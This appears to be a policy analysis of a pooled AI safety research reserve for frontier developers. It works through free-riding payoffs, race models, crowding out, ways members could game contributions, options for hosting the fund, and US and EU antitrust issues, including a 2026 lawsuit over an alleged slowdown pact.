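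Suppose five developers are considering a reserve, and every dollar in it produces research worth $0.30 to each of them. A developer that contributes a dollar loses $0.70, but the group gains $0.50 because the research is worth $1.50 to the five together.

If the contribution is $100 million each, one developer's gain or loss depends on how many of the others pay.

| Other developers that pay | If it pays too | If it doesn't pay |
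|---|---|---|
| None | −$70 million | $0 |
| One | −$40 million | $30 million |
| Two | −$10 million | $60 million |
| Three | $20 million | $90 million |
| Four | $50 million | $120 million |

The developer is $70 million better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all five keep their money, there is no reserve, and each misses out on a gain of $50 million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, notes that free-riding holds back safety spending "even when all parties recognize the collective benefits".

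The $0.30 figure is invented, and the result depends on it. If it were below $0.20, the developers would lose money as a group, though the public might still gain from the research. If it were above $1, each developer would pay without any agreement.

### A pledge that binds only if all five sign

The developers could sign a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed. A developer that refuses then gets nothing, because there is no reserve, while one that signs can expect $50 million. Signing is also safe, since no developer owes anything until the last one signs.

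Under the unanimity condition, a single refusal cancels the plan. A developer may still have good reason to refuse, because the other four would each gain $20 million by going ahead without it. If it expects them to do that, it can hold out and collect $120 million of free research. The condition works only if that developer believes the others would abandon the plan if it refused.

Alternatively, the pledge could take effect with four signatures, so one developer could refuse without blocking it. If any of the four then left, the pledge would collapse, because the remaining three would each lose $10 million by paying. But all five developers would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign.

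Developers also differ in how much they would benefit. One that gains only $0.15 from each dollar contributed would pay $100 million for research worth $75 million to it, so it would refuse even a unanimous pledge. If it paid $60 million instead, it would come out $9 million ahead, and each of the others would still gain $38 million. But once developers know such discounts exist, each has a reason to claim that it benefits little from shared research.

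The pledge also has to bind the companies that sign it. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but sets no penalties. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. A reserve has the same problem if members can stop paying without a penalty, because they would then face the incentives shown in the table above.

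### Paying in and cutting back

Even when every member pays, safety research may grow by less than the amount contributed, because members may cut their own safety work. If five members pay $100 million each, and each dollar replaces $0.40 of a member's own safety spending, in-house spending falls by $200 million and total spending rises by $300 million.

The estimate for the chipmakers' consortium SEMATECH is too uncertain to show how much of this crowding out to expect from AI developers. Crowding out would do the most harm if developers dropped their most valuable safety work. If a dollar of the dropped work did 2.5 times as much for safety as a dollar from the reserve, perhaps because the work used an unreleased model, the reserve would produce no net gain in safety.

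Crowding out could also be complete, as a model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) helps to show. In the model, one company provides an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider and the firms can all pay for extra safety training, and the firms bear the cost of accidents, such as bad legal advice to a customer. Each firm's protection comes from its own training data plus a contribution from the provider's data.

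Suppose a firm wants the equivalent of 100,000 training examples. If the provider increases its supply from 30,000 to 60,000, the firm cuts its own collection from 70,000 to 40,000. The total stays at 100,000, and total safety rises only once the provider supplies more than that.

In a related model, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak minimum requirement can reduce safety investment. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the other model's simpler treatment of costs and its omission of competition and bargaining.

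In Tsoy's model, firms that compete for customers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the model covers everyday errors that cost a firm money, not catastrophes. Developers already have commercial reasons to prevent everyday errors, so a reserve that paid for this work would probably replace a lot of in-house spending. It would replace less if it paid for research that its members had been neglecting.

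Members could each agree to spend at least as much on their own safety work as they did before joining. They would need a reliable record of that spending, which no developer publishes. A company planning to join could also cut its safety budget the year before to lower the amount it would have to maintain.

### Would a payment that rises with competition slow the race?

If the contribution rate rises with competition, the reserve collects the most when developers have the strongest reasons to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents a simple model of those reasons.

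In one model of AI development, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when every team chooses:

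safety = μ ÷ (e × number of teams)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. The table sets μ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |

The model contains no payments, but we can infer that, to slow the race, a payment would have to reduce what a team gains by lowering its safety. If every member owes a higher contribution no matter who wins, lowering safety improves a team's chances by just as much as before, so the higher rate pays for more research without slowing the race.

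A payment could slow the race by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, for instance by making the winner share much of its profits. In the table, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. Raising the contribution rate from 2% to 3% would barely change the gap between winning and losing.

A rising rate might even put more pressure on a developer that is already behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought more money and faster progress but a greater risk of a setback. Those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind in which a player facing a cautious rival earns 1.0 in a round by playing safe and 2.4 by playing unsafe.

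The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one company's mistake could ruin everyone. But it does give members a reason to base each company's payments on its own revenue or compute spending, so that a developer in financial trouble owes less.

The Armstrong model also leaves out why teams invest in the race at all, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. Both can end up accelerating even though they would be better off slowing down together. A reserve whose members all come from one country would not address that problem.

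### Would better safety research make developers faster or more careful?

In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety research partly by speeding up. Three companies each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of being early.

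Gan measures how much safety a company demands in return for waiting a month. The three companies acting as a group would accept the delay if it cut cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by 0.25 percentage points. A company racing the other two would demand a cut of 8.3 points, 7.5 of them because it is competing for the prize. The racing companies put half their compute into capability research and get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the research share that maximised their joint profit, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

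Gan then requires every company to raise its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the companies raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The model probably exaggerates that increase, because the two shares add up to 100% and leave no compute for customers. The companies' payoff in the model doesn't include revenue from services, but a real developer that stopped serving customers would lose most of its income.

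Gan also tests what happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive, which is closer to what a reserve might achieve by publishing useful findings. If companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The speedup cancels about a quarter of the reduction, and between 26% and 34% of it for the larger improvements he tests.

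Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can keep pace with safety and avoid the danger.

If the yearly rate of danger is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety, two firms that start level with each other and with safety do at least as well by keeping pace as by racing when:

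yearly danger from racing ≥ (1 − g) × g₀

Here g₀ is the yearly growth in profits if both race at full speed, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of that full speed. If profits would grow by 50% a year and safety progresses at a fifth of full speed, the danger has to be at least 40% a year. If a reserve doubled the speed of safety progress, 30% would be enough, because firms that wait for safety would give up less growth.

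That condition compares only what the firms do together. Either firm might still gain by breaking away, and Fudenberg and Koh find that even safety progress close to the firms' top speed doesn't rule out a race. Their model also fixes the rate of safety progress in advance, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, so neither can show whether rivals would pay to raise that rate.

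The two results differ largely because Gan's companies choose a speed once and can't respond if a rival accelerates. Real developers can respond, but they may learn about a rival's unreleased model late. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain as this delay grows, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. A reserve would do more to encourage restraint if its auditors could also tell members how far the other members had progressed.

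Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect. With five teams, μ of 1 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a 60% chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's capability and 67% if all of them know everyone's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. But the teams in that model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more applicable to companies that will compete again with the next model.

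Trust also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that must decide whether to permanently stop developing a technology. If they have little confidence in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high.

It is also unclear whether a group of cautious companies would slow the rest. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model in which companies slow down when a rival credibly promises slower, safer development. In Gan's model, when one company cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three companies.

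*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the source of the Chicago model, studies how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the outcome safer, so a levy could do some harm by taking resources away. The reserve's spending would have to improve safety enough to offset that harm.

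A contribution based on compute spending also makes compute slightly more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, among similar competitors, higher compute prices promote safety only if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. A 2% charge is probably too small to matter much either way. Members can expect a reserve to fund research, but they will need a separate agreement if they want to slow development.

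### How members could game the rules

A member that has to pay for safety research has a reason to relabel other work as safety research, and it knows far more about that work than any auditor. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that developers publish the results and code of everything they run on compulsory safety compute.

Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $30 million advantage over its rivals if the result stayed secret. If the company runs it on reserve chips and has to publish the result, it still pays the $10 million but loses most or all of the advantage, so it would do better to use its other chips. Auditors then mainly have to check that the company published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for.

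Companies may keep their production code out of the published experiments, so a safety method that works in those experiments might fail on their real models. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions to publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies still published any progress on capabilities.

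The group also considers letting companies keep the work private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability findings in its main models. This would keep the research closer to real systems, but it relies on auditors' judgement, which compulsory publication is meant to avoid. A reserve could require publication for most projects and use private audits for those that need an unreleased model.

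Members can also reduce their payments by moving spending out of the contribution base. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have an outside company generate training data with AI and then buy the results. If a member bought $1 billion of data this way and recorded it as something other than compute, its 2% contribution would fall by $20 million.

The group's own plan would deal with this by banning developers from buying AI-generated data. That seems excessive for a reserve, which could count such purchases as compute spending. Auditors would then have to examine suppliers' contracts as well as the members' own chips, and companies would keep inventing new arrangements.

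A member that is short of cash may press the reserve to release money early, especially if its own safety team can receive grants. The reserve could then pay salaries that the company would otherwise have paid. Members could bar each company from voting on its own grants, or give grants only to outsiders. But a company that can't receive grants may see less reason to join.

The most serious problem for a reserve meant to last through a slump is that members may quit during one. In the five-developer example, a member that leaves saves $100 million a year and loses research worth $30 million, so it gains $70 million. The remaining four still benefit. If another leaves, the last three each lose $10 million a year and have reason to leave too.

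Members could require a deposit that anyone who leaves early would forfeit. To deter a company from leaving during a two-year slump, the deposit would need to exceed $140 million. If cash is so scarce that the company values each dollar at $1.50, the figure rises to $240 million. A deposit that large would discourage companies from joining, and a company close to bankruptcy might leave anyway.

The reserve should not refund contributions when a member leaves. If it did, members would rush to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and the reserve would be empty when researchers needed it.

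### Paying before or after a disaster

If a reserve can pay for emergency work after an accident, members may take less care to prevent one. This moral hazard is smaller than in insurance, because the money goes to researchers and not to the developer that caused the harm. But a developer could still neglect a known weakness and expect the reserve to pay for a fix. Members could require the developer responsible to repay the cost, though it might not be able to after a serious accident.

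In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a disaster causes more damage than the responsible developer can pay for, the other developers should cover the rest. If a disaster cost $300 billion and the responsible company could pay $100 billion, four equally risky competitors would each owe $50 billion.

Friedman would divide the bill among companies by risk, so safer companies would owe less. He would estimate risk with a formula that might use compute, model size and AI revenue, and he compares this with how the FDIC calculates banks' assessments. But these inputs mostly measure how large a company is. A careful developer and a careless one with the same compute, model size and revenue would owe the same amount unless the formula also included direct evidence about their safeguards.

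The main attraction is that companies would have a reason to watch one another. Each could owe billions because of a rival's mistake, so they might demand outside audits, agree on safety practices and share tools for making models safer. Friedman hopes they would act faster than a regulator because they know more about the technology.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman suggests that the other companies should normally pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. He recognises that this could be a problem if the company is close to an important safety breakthrough, or if a less careful competitor might buy its staff and technology after it fails. He therefore considers having the other companies pay earlier, through loans that the responsible company must repay.

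The plan also depends on courts holding the responsible company liable. Some disasters would cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

Shared liability would compensate victims without creating a research fund, but it might make companies more willing to pay into one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that leaves $200 billion for the other companies to pay. Each of five equally risky developers would owe an average of $400 million a year. If a $500 million reserve reduced the chance from 1% to 0.9%, it would save each of them an average of $40 million a year, or $0.08 for every dollar in the reserve.

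Shared liability would make free-riding less attractive by raising a developer's benefit from each pooled dollar from $0.30 to $0.38. The developer would still lose $0.62 on each dollar it paid in and would prefer to let the others pay, so the reserve would still need a binding agreement.

If developers paid only after a disaster, they would also owe the most when they could least afford it, because a disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer would probably drive customers and investors away from the others. Banks faced a similar problem in 2009, when the FDIC's assessments exceeded the whole industry's profit. Research that begins after the disaster is also too late to prevent it.

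Compulsory insurance falls between the two, because companies pay premiums beforehand and insurers have a reason to prevent claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that a law could require developers to insure through a company they own together, which would in effect force them to do joint safety research. But insurers would be unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI that don't affect their customers' existing products. A shared reserve could fund that work if its members were willing to wait for results that might never help the models they sell.

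## Who could run a reserve, and would competition law allow it?

A reserve needs someone to hold the money, collect what members owe and keep paying researchers when a member wants its money back. It also has to comply with competition law, because it would be an agreement among competitors. Four leading developers are already defending a lawsuit alleging that their public support for slowing AI is an illegal pact.

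### Four possible hosts

An industry body, an independent trustee or a government agency could hold a common fund. Alternatively, a law could make each developer pay for safety research separately. Nobody has tried any of these with an AI reserve, so the table shows how each would probably work.

| Host | Who sets the contribution rate | Who can refuse a release | What happens if a member doesn't pay | What happens when a member leaves |
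|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | The members, by vote | A board the members appoint | The body can sue or expel it | It owes nothing after its notice period |
| Independent trustee or foundation | The founding contract, usually by formula | The trustee, for reasons listed in the contract | The trustee can sue | Its past payments stay in the fund |
| Government agency | Lawmakers, or the agency within limits they set | The agency, subject to the courts | The agency can fine it | It must keep paying while the law covers its business |
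| Legal duty with no common fund | Lawmakers or a regulator | Nobody controls a shared release, but a regulator can reject spending that doesn't qualify | The regulator can fine it | The duty ends if it closes or moves beyond the law's reach |

An industry body is the easiest host to set up, and its staff would know the research well. But the companies most eager to save cash in a slump would have a vote on whether to release the reserve. The AI Safety Fund moved closer to this arrangement when its independent administrator closed and the contributors' own association took over.

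A trustee has to follow the purpose written into the trust, even if the companies that funded the trust change their minds. But it can't raise the rate beyond what the contract allows or charge a developer that never signed it. It may also hesitate to annoy members whose next payment it needs. The contract should name a successor in case the trustee closes.

A government agency can compel payment, as the FDIC did when it collected three years of assessments from banks in advance. A US agency normally has to hand money it receives to the Treasury unless Congress lets it keep it, so a reserve run by an agency would need its own law. Congress could later change that law and spend the balance on something else.

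The AI Futures Project proposes compulsory compute shares, a legal duty with no common fund. To make such a duty counter-cyclical, lawmakers would have to require saving as well as spending. In a boom, a developer that spends $10 billion on compute might set aside 3%, or $300 million, then spend $200 million of that and save $100 million for a slump. Its own researchers could use the money for work on unreleased models. University groups would get nothing unless the law required outside grants, and a bankrupt developer's savings might go to its creditors.

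An independent trustee seems the best choice to run a voluntary reserve. Universities tended to hold money back after bad investment years, and developers would have even stronger reasons to do so if they controlled the reserve. The members' experts could still advise on projects, as long as they could not block a release that the formula required.

### Making a promise hard to withdraw

Members can make their promises more reliable by paying early. Suppose five members each owe $100 million a year, and two of them leave at the start of a two-year slump.

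| | Contributions available in slump year 1 | Contributions available in slump year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members pay during the year | $300 million | $300 million |
| Members pay one year ahead | $500 million | $300 million |
| Members pay two years ahead | $500 million | $500 million |

Paying two years ahead protects the whole programme through this slump, but each member must pay $200 million before researchers need it. If a member could earn 10% a year on that money in its business, paying early costs it about $20 million a year, minus its share of any interest the fund earns. The cost would be much higher for a company that can borrow only at 18%.

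Escrow is another way to keep members from backing out. A member gives money to a neutral third party, usually a bank or law firm, which must pay it to the reserve when agreed conditions are met. Members might agree that the money goes to researchers once an auditor confirms that the members' combined revenue has fallen for two quarters. An escrow agent can check a figure like that, but it can't judge whether a new model is dangerous or a grant application is good. Escrow works for releases triggered by the formula, but emergency releases still need a trustee or committee.

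Neither method fully protects the money if a member goes bankrupt. Creditors may claim money in escrow if the member still has a right to get it back. In the United States, they can also try to recover some payments the member made in the two years before bankruptcy, if it was already insolvent and got too little in return. After FTX failed, its new managers tried to recover money from grant recipients. An outright payment during a boom, when the member is clearly solvent, is much safer than one made as its business collapses.

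### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a joint safety standards body, though it would not be a reserve. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the planned body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively called their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the administration.

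*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report by 李, describes the authority's functions in more detail. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

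The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The money would attract skilled staff and pay for the compute for large-scale model testing.

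A testing body needs compute when developers are ready to release models, which may be most often in a boom. A shared safety reserve would instead save some of its money in a boom and pay for research that might take years. The reported plan does not provide for such savings. The testing body and the reserve could still work together, since auditors certified by the authority could check what the reserve's members owed and whether they were relabelling other work as safety research.

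The developers modeled the planned authority on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. But the planned authority would have neither advantage. It appears to be still in preparation, with no confirmed launch by late November 2026.

### Joint research and agreed slowdowns

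American antitrust law would treat a research fund very differently from an agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, but the Supreme Court has long read it as banning only unreasonable ones. Some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and agreements that do nothing but limit output, are illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm.

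Joint research usually falls under the rule of reason because it can produce knowledge that no member would have paid for alone, while leaving members free to sell competing products. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that American authorities accept that rivals can benefit the public by sharing know-how and costs. It also warns AI developers against using a good cause as cover for agreements that harm consumers.

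*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, distinguishes between companies agreeing to slow development and companies agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A court could treat an agreement to slow development as a limit on output, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

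Sharing compute budgets is legally riskier than funding research, because a budget can reveal when a company plans to train its next model and how large that model will be. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats talks about training investment, model capabilities and release dates as legally riskier than exchanging technical warnings. Companies that know one another's plans can all hold back on investment or releases without signing an agreement.

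A reserve could leak these figures by accident. Anyone who knows that a member paid $200 million at a rate of 2% can work out that it spent $10 billion on compute. The trustee should receive each member's figures in confidence and publish only totals, after a delay. Even a total can reveal too much when there are few members. If there are only two, each could subtract its own spending from the total and learn the other's.

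Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see whether every member has paid, so an auditor would have to confirm publicly that they all had, without giving the amounts. Secrecy also keeps members from learning about each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies would race less if they learned sooner how far their rivals had advanced, but sharing that information could get members into legal trouble.

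Members also have to be careful about what they contribute. A small cash payment leaves each free to decide how much to build and sell. If they all agreed to withhold a large share of their chips from customers, a plaintiff could argue that they were limiting output.

### What the research act protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who later wins a case against the venture can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. The usual antitrust award is three times the loss, so a claim worth $300 million could fall to about $100 million.

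Holland & Knight considers the act's protection only partial. The act does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices beyond what the research reasonably requires. It also excludes agreements about how members market their products, and most agreements that require or restrict members' other research. A clause requiring each member to maintain its own safety spending, to guard against crowding out, might therefore lose the act's protection. Losing protection would not make the clause illegal, but it would expose members to more legal risk.

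Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over special treatment suggests. But a business review letter can't stop customers or competitors from suing.

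Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more worried about legal uncertainty, because even a weak antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating. He favours clearer guidance, of the kind Anthropic asked for in 2024, and possibly new laws. He lists shared compute for safety work among the useful forms of cooperation and suggests that it could help smaller developers too.

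Antitrust is one of several legal problems. Holland & Knight's list of risks for slowdown agreements includes trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders. A reserve could run into export controls if it lent advanced chips to researchers abroad, and directors could face claims that they had breached their duties if they approved large payments that their company could never recover.

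### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the most advanced AI work until safety research could catch up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He thought the US government should help arrange the talks, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

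Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane also said the three companies could work together on safety without the waiver Anthropic had proposed, Business Today reported.

These positions are compatible if OpenAI meant tests and research while Amodei also meant limits on pace. But the requests seem to have grown broader. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a wide exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

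Officials were sceptical. Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought developers could do safety work under existing law and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That policy is a useful precedent for sharing warnings about model weaknesses, but much less useful for agreements on when to release a model.

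The White House Accord of 29 September may have given companies some political cover. Its four commitments call for internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and an independent board committee to receive the results. The accord also says the companies will "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this line could matter more than the commitments if in practice it serves as the waiver Amodei wanted.

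A court probably would not treat the Accord as an antitrust exemption, because only Congress can create a new one and the signatories described their commitments as voluntary. The Accord might help a company show that its meetings had a legitimate purpose, but it would not protect an agreement made at those meetings to delay products. It also contains no promise to pool money for research, though it leaves open whether its steps might later become law.

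### The lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a California federal court on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say that the companies agreed to slow improvements and that this makes their subscriptions worth less.

Much of the alleged agreement took place in public. Amodei published his essay, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed his proposals the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from the companies' own statements. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior staff at several developers, about the competitive pressure that keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

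The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement, since companies can legally hold the same opinion or follow a rival's lead. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

A suit like this would be much harder to win against a research fund that left product decisions to each member. But if executives praised the fund as a way to slow one another down, a future plaintiff could quote them as evidence.

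The case is still at an early stage. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split off its part of the case and take it to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal. Whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection was also unsettled, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put that question to contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published the next day.

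### Smaller developers and the charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. CNA reports that he agrees AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Two days later, Altman said it was good for the industry to coordinate so that it had time to develop AI safely. He was not replying directly to Gomez, and his remark doesn't address the complaint about who takes part. The planned Standards Authority would partly address it by testing only models above some level of capability, which would spare many smaller developers at first. But those developers might also have no say in standards that would apply to them later. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry about this, especially for developers of open models.

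Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a position between the two. He thinks the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. On that view, a reserve could be lawful without an exemption, but calling it a safety project would not excuse members that used it to shut out competitors.

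A reserve could put outsiders at a disadvantage by giving its members early access to new tests, as SEMATECH did with equipment. If customers or regulators then began to demand those tests, outsiders would start months behind. Releasing the tests to everyone at once would avoid this, though it would give companies less reason to join. The reserve could also set aside some board seats for smaller developers and charge them a percentage of their compute spending, with no minimum. At 2%, a company that spent $10 million on compute would pay $200,000.

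### European law

A reserve with members or customers in Europe would also have to comply with EU competition law, which exempts many joint research agreements from its general ban on deals that restrict competition. According to the EU's 2023 research regulation, which Felstead quotes, joint research is likely to do the most good when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets. One developer with spare chips and another with better testing tools would fit that description well.

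For competitors, the automatic exemption generally applies only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. Together, the largest AI developers could easily exceed that, depending on how regulators define the market. Their reserve could still be legal, but they would have to show that its benefits outweighed any harm to competition. The exemption also requires that all parties have access to the final results. It doesn't cover agreements that limit members' output or sales, or stop them from doing independent research in unrelated fields.
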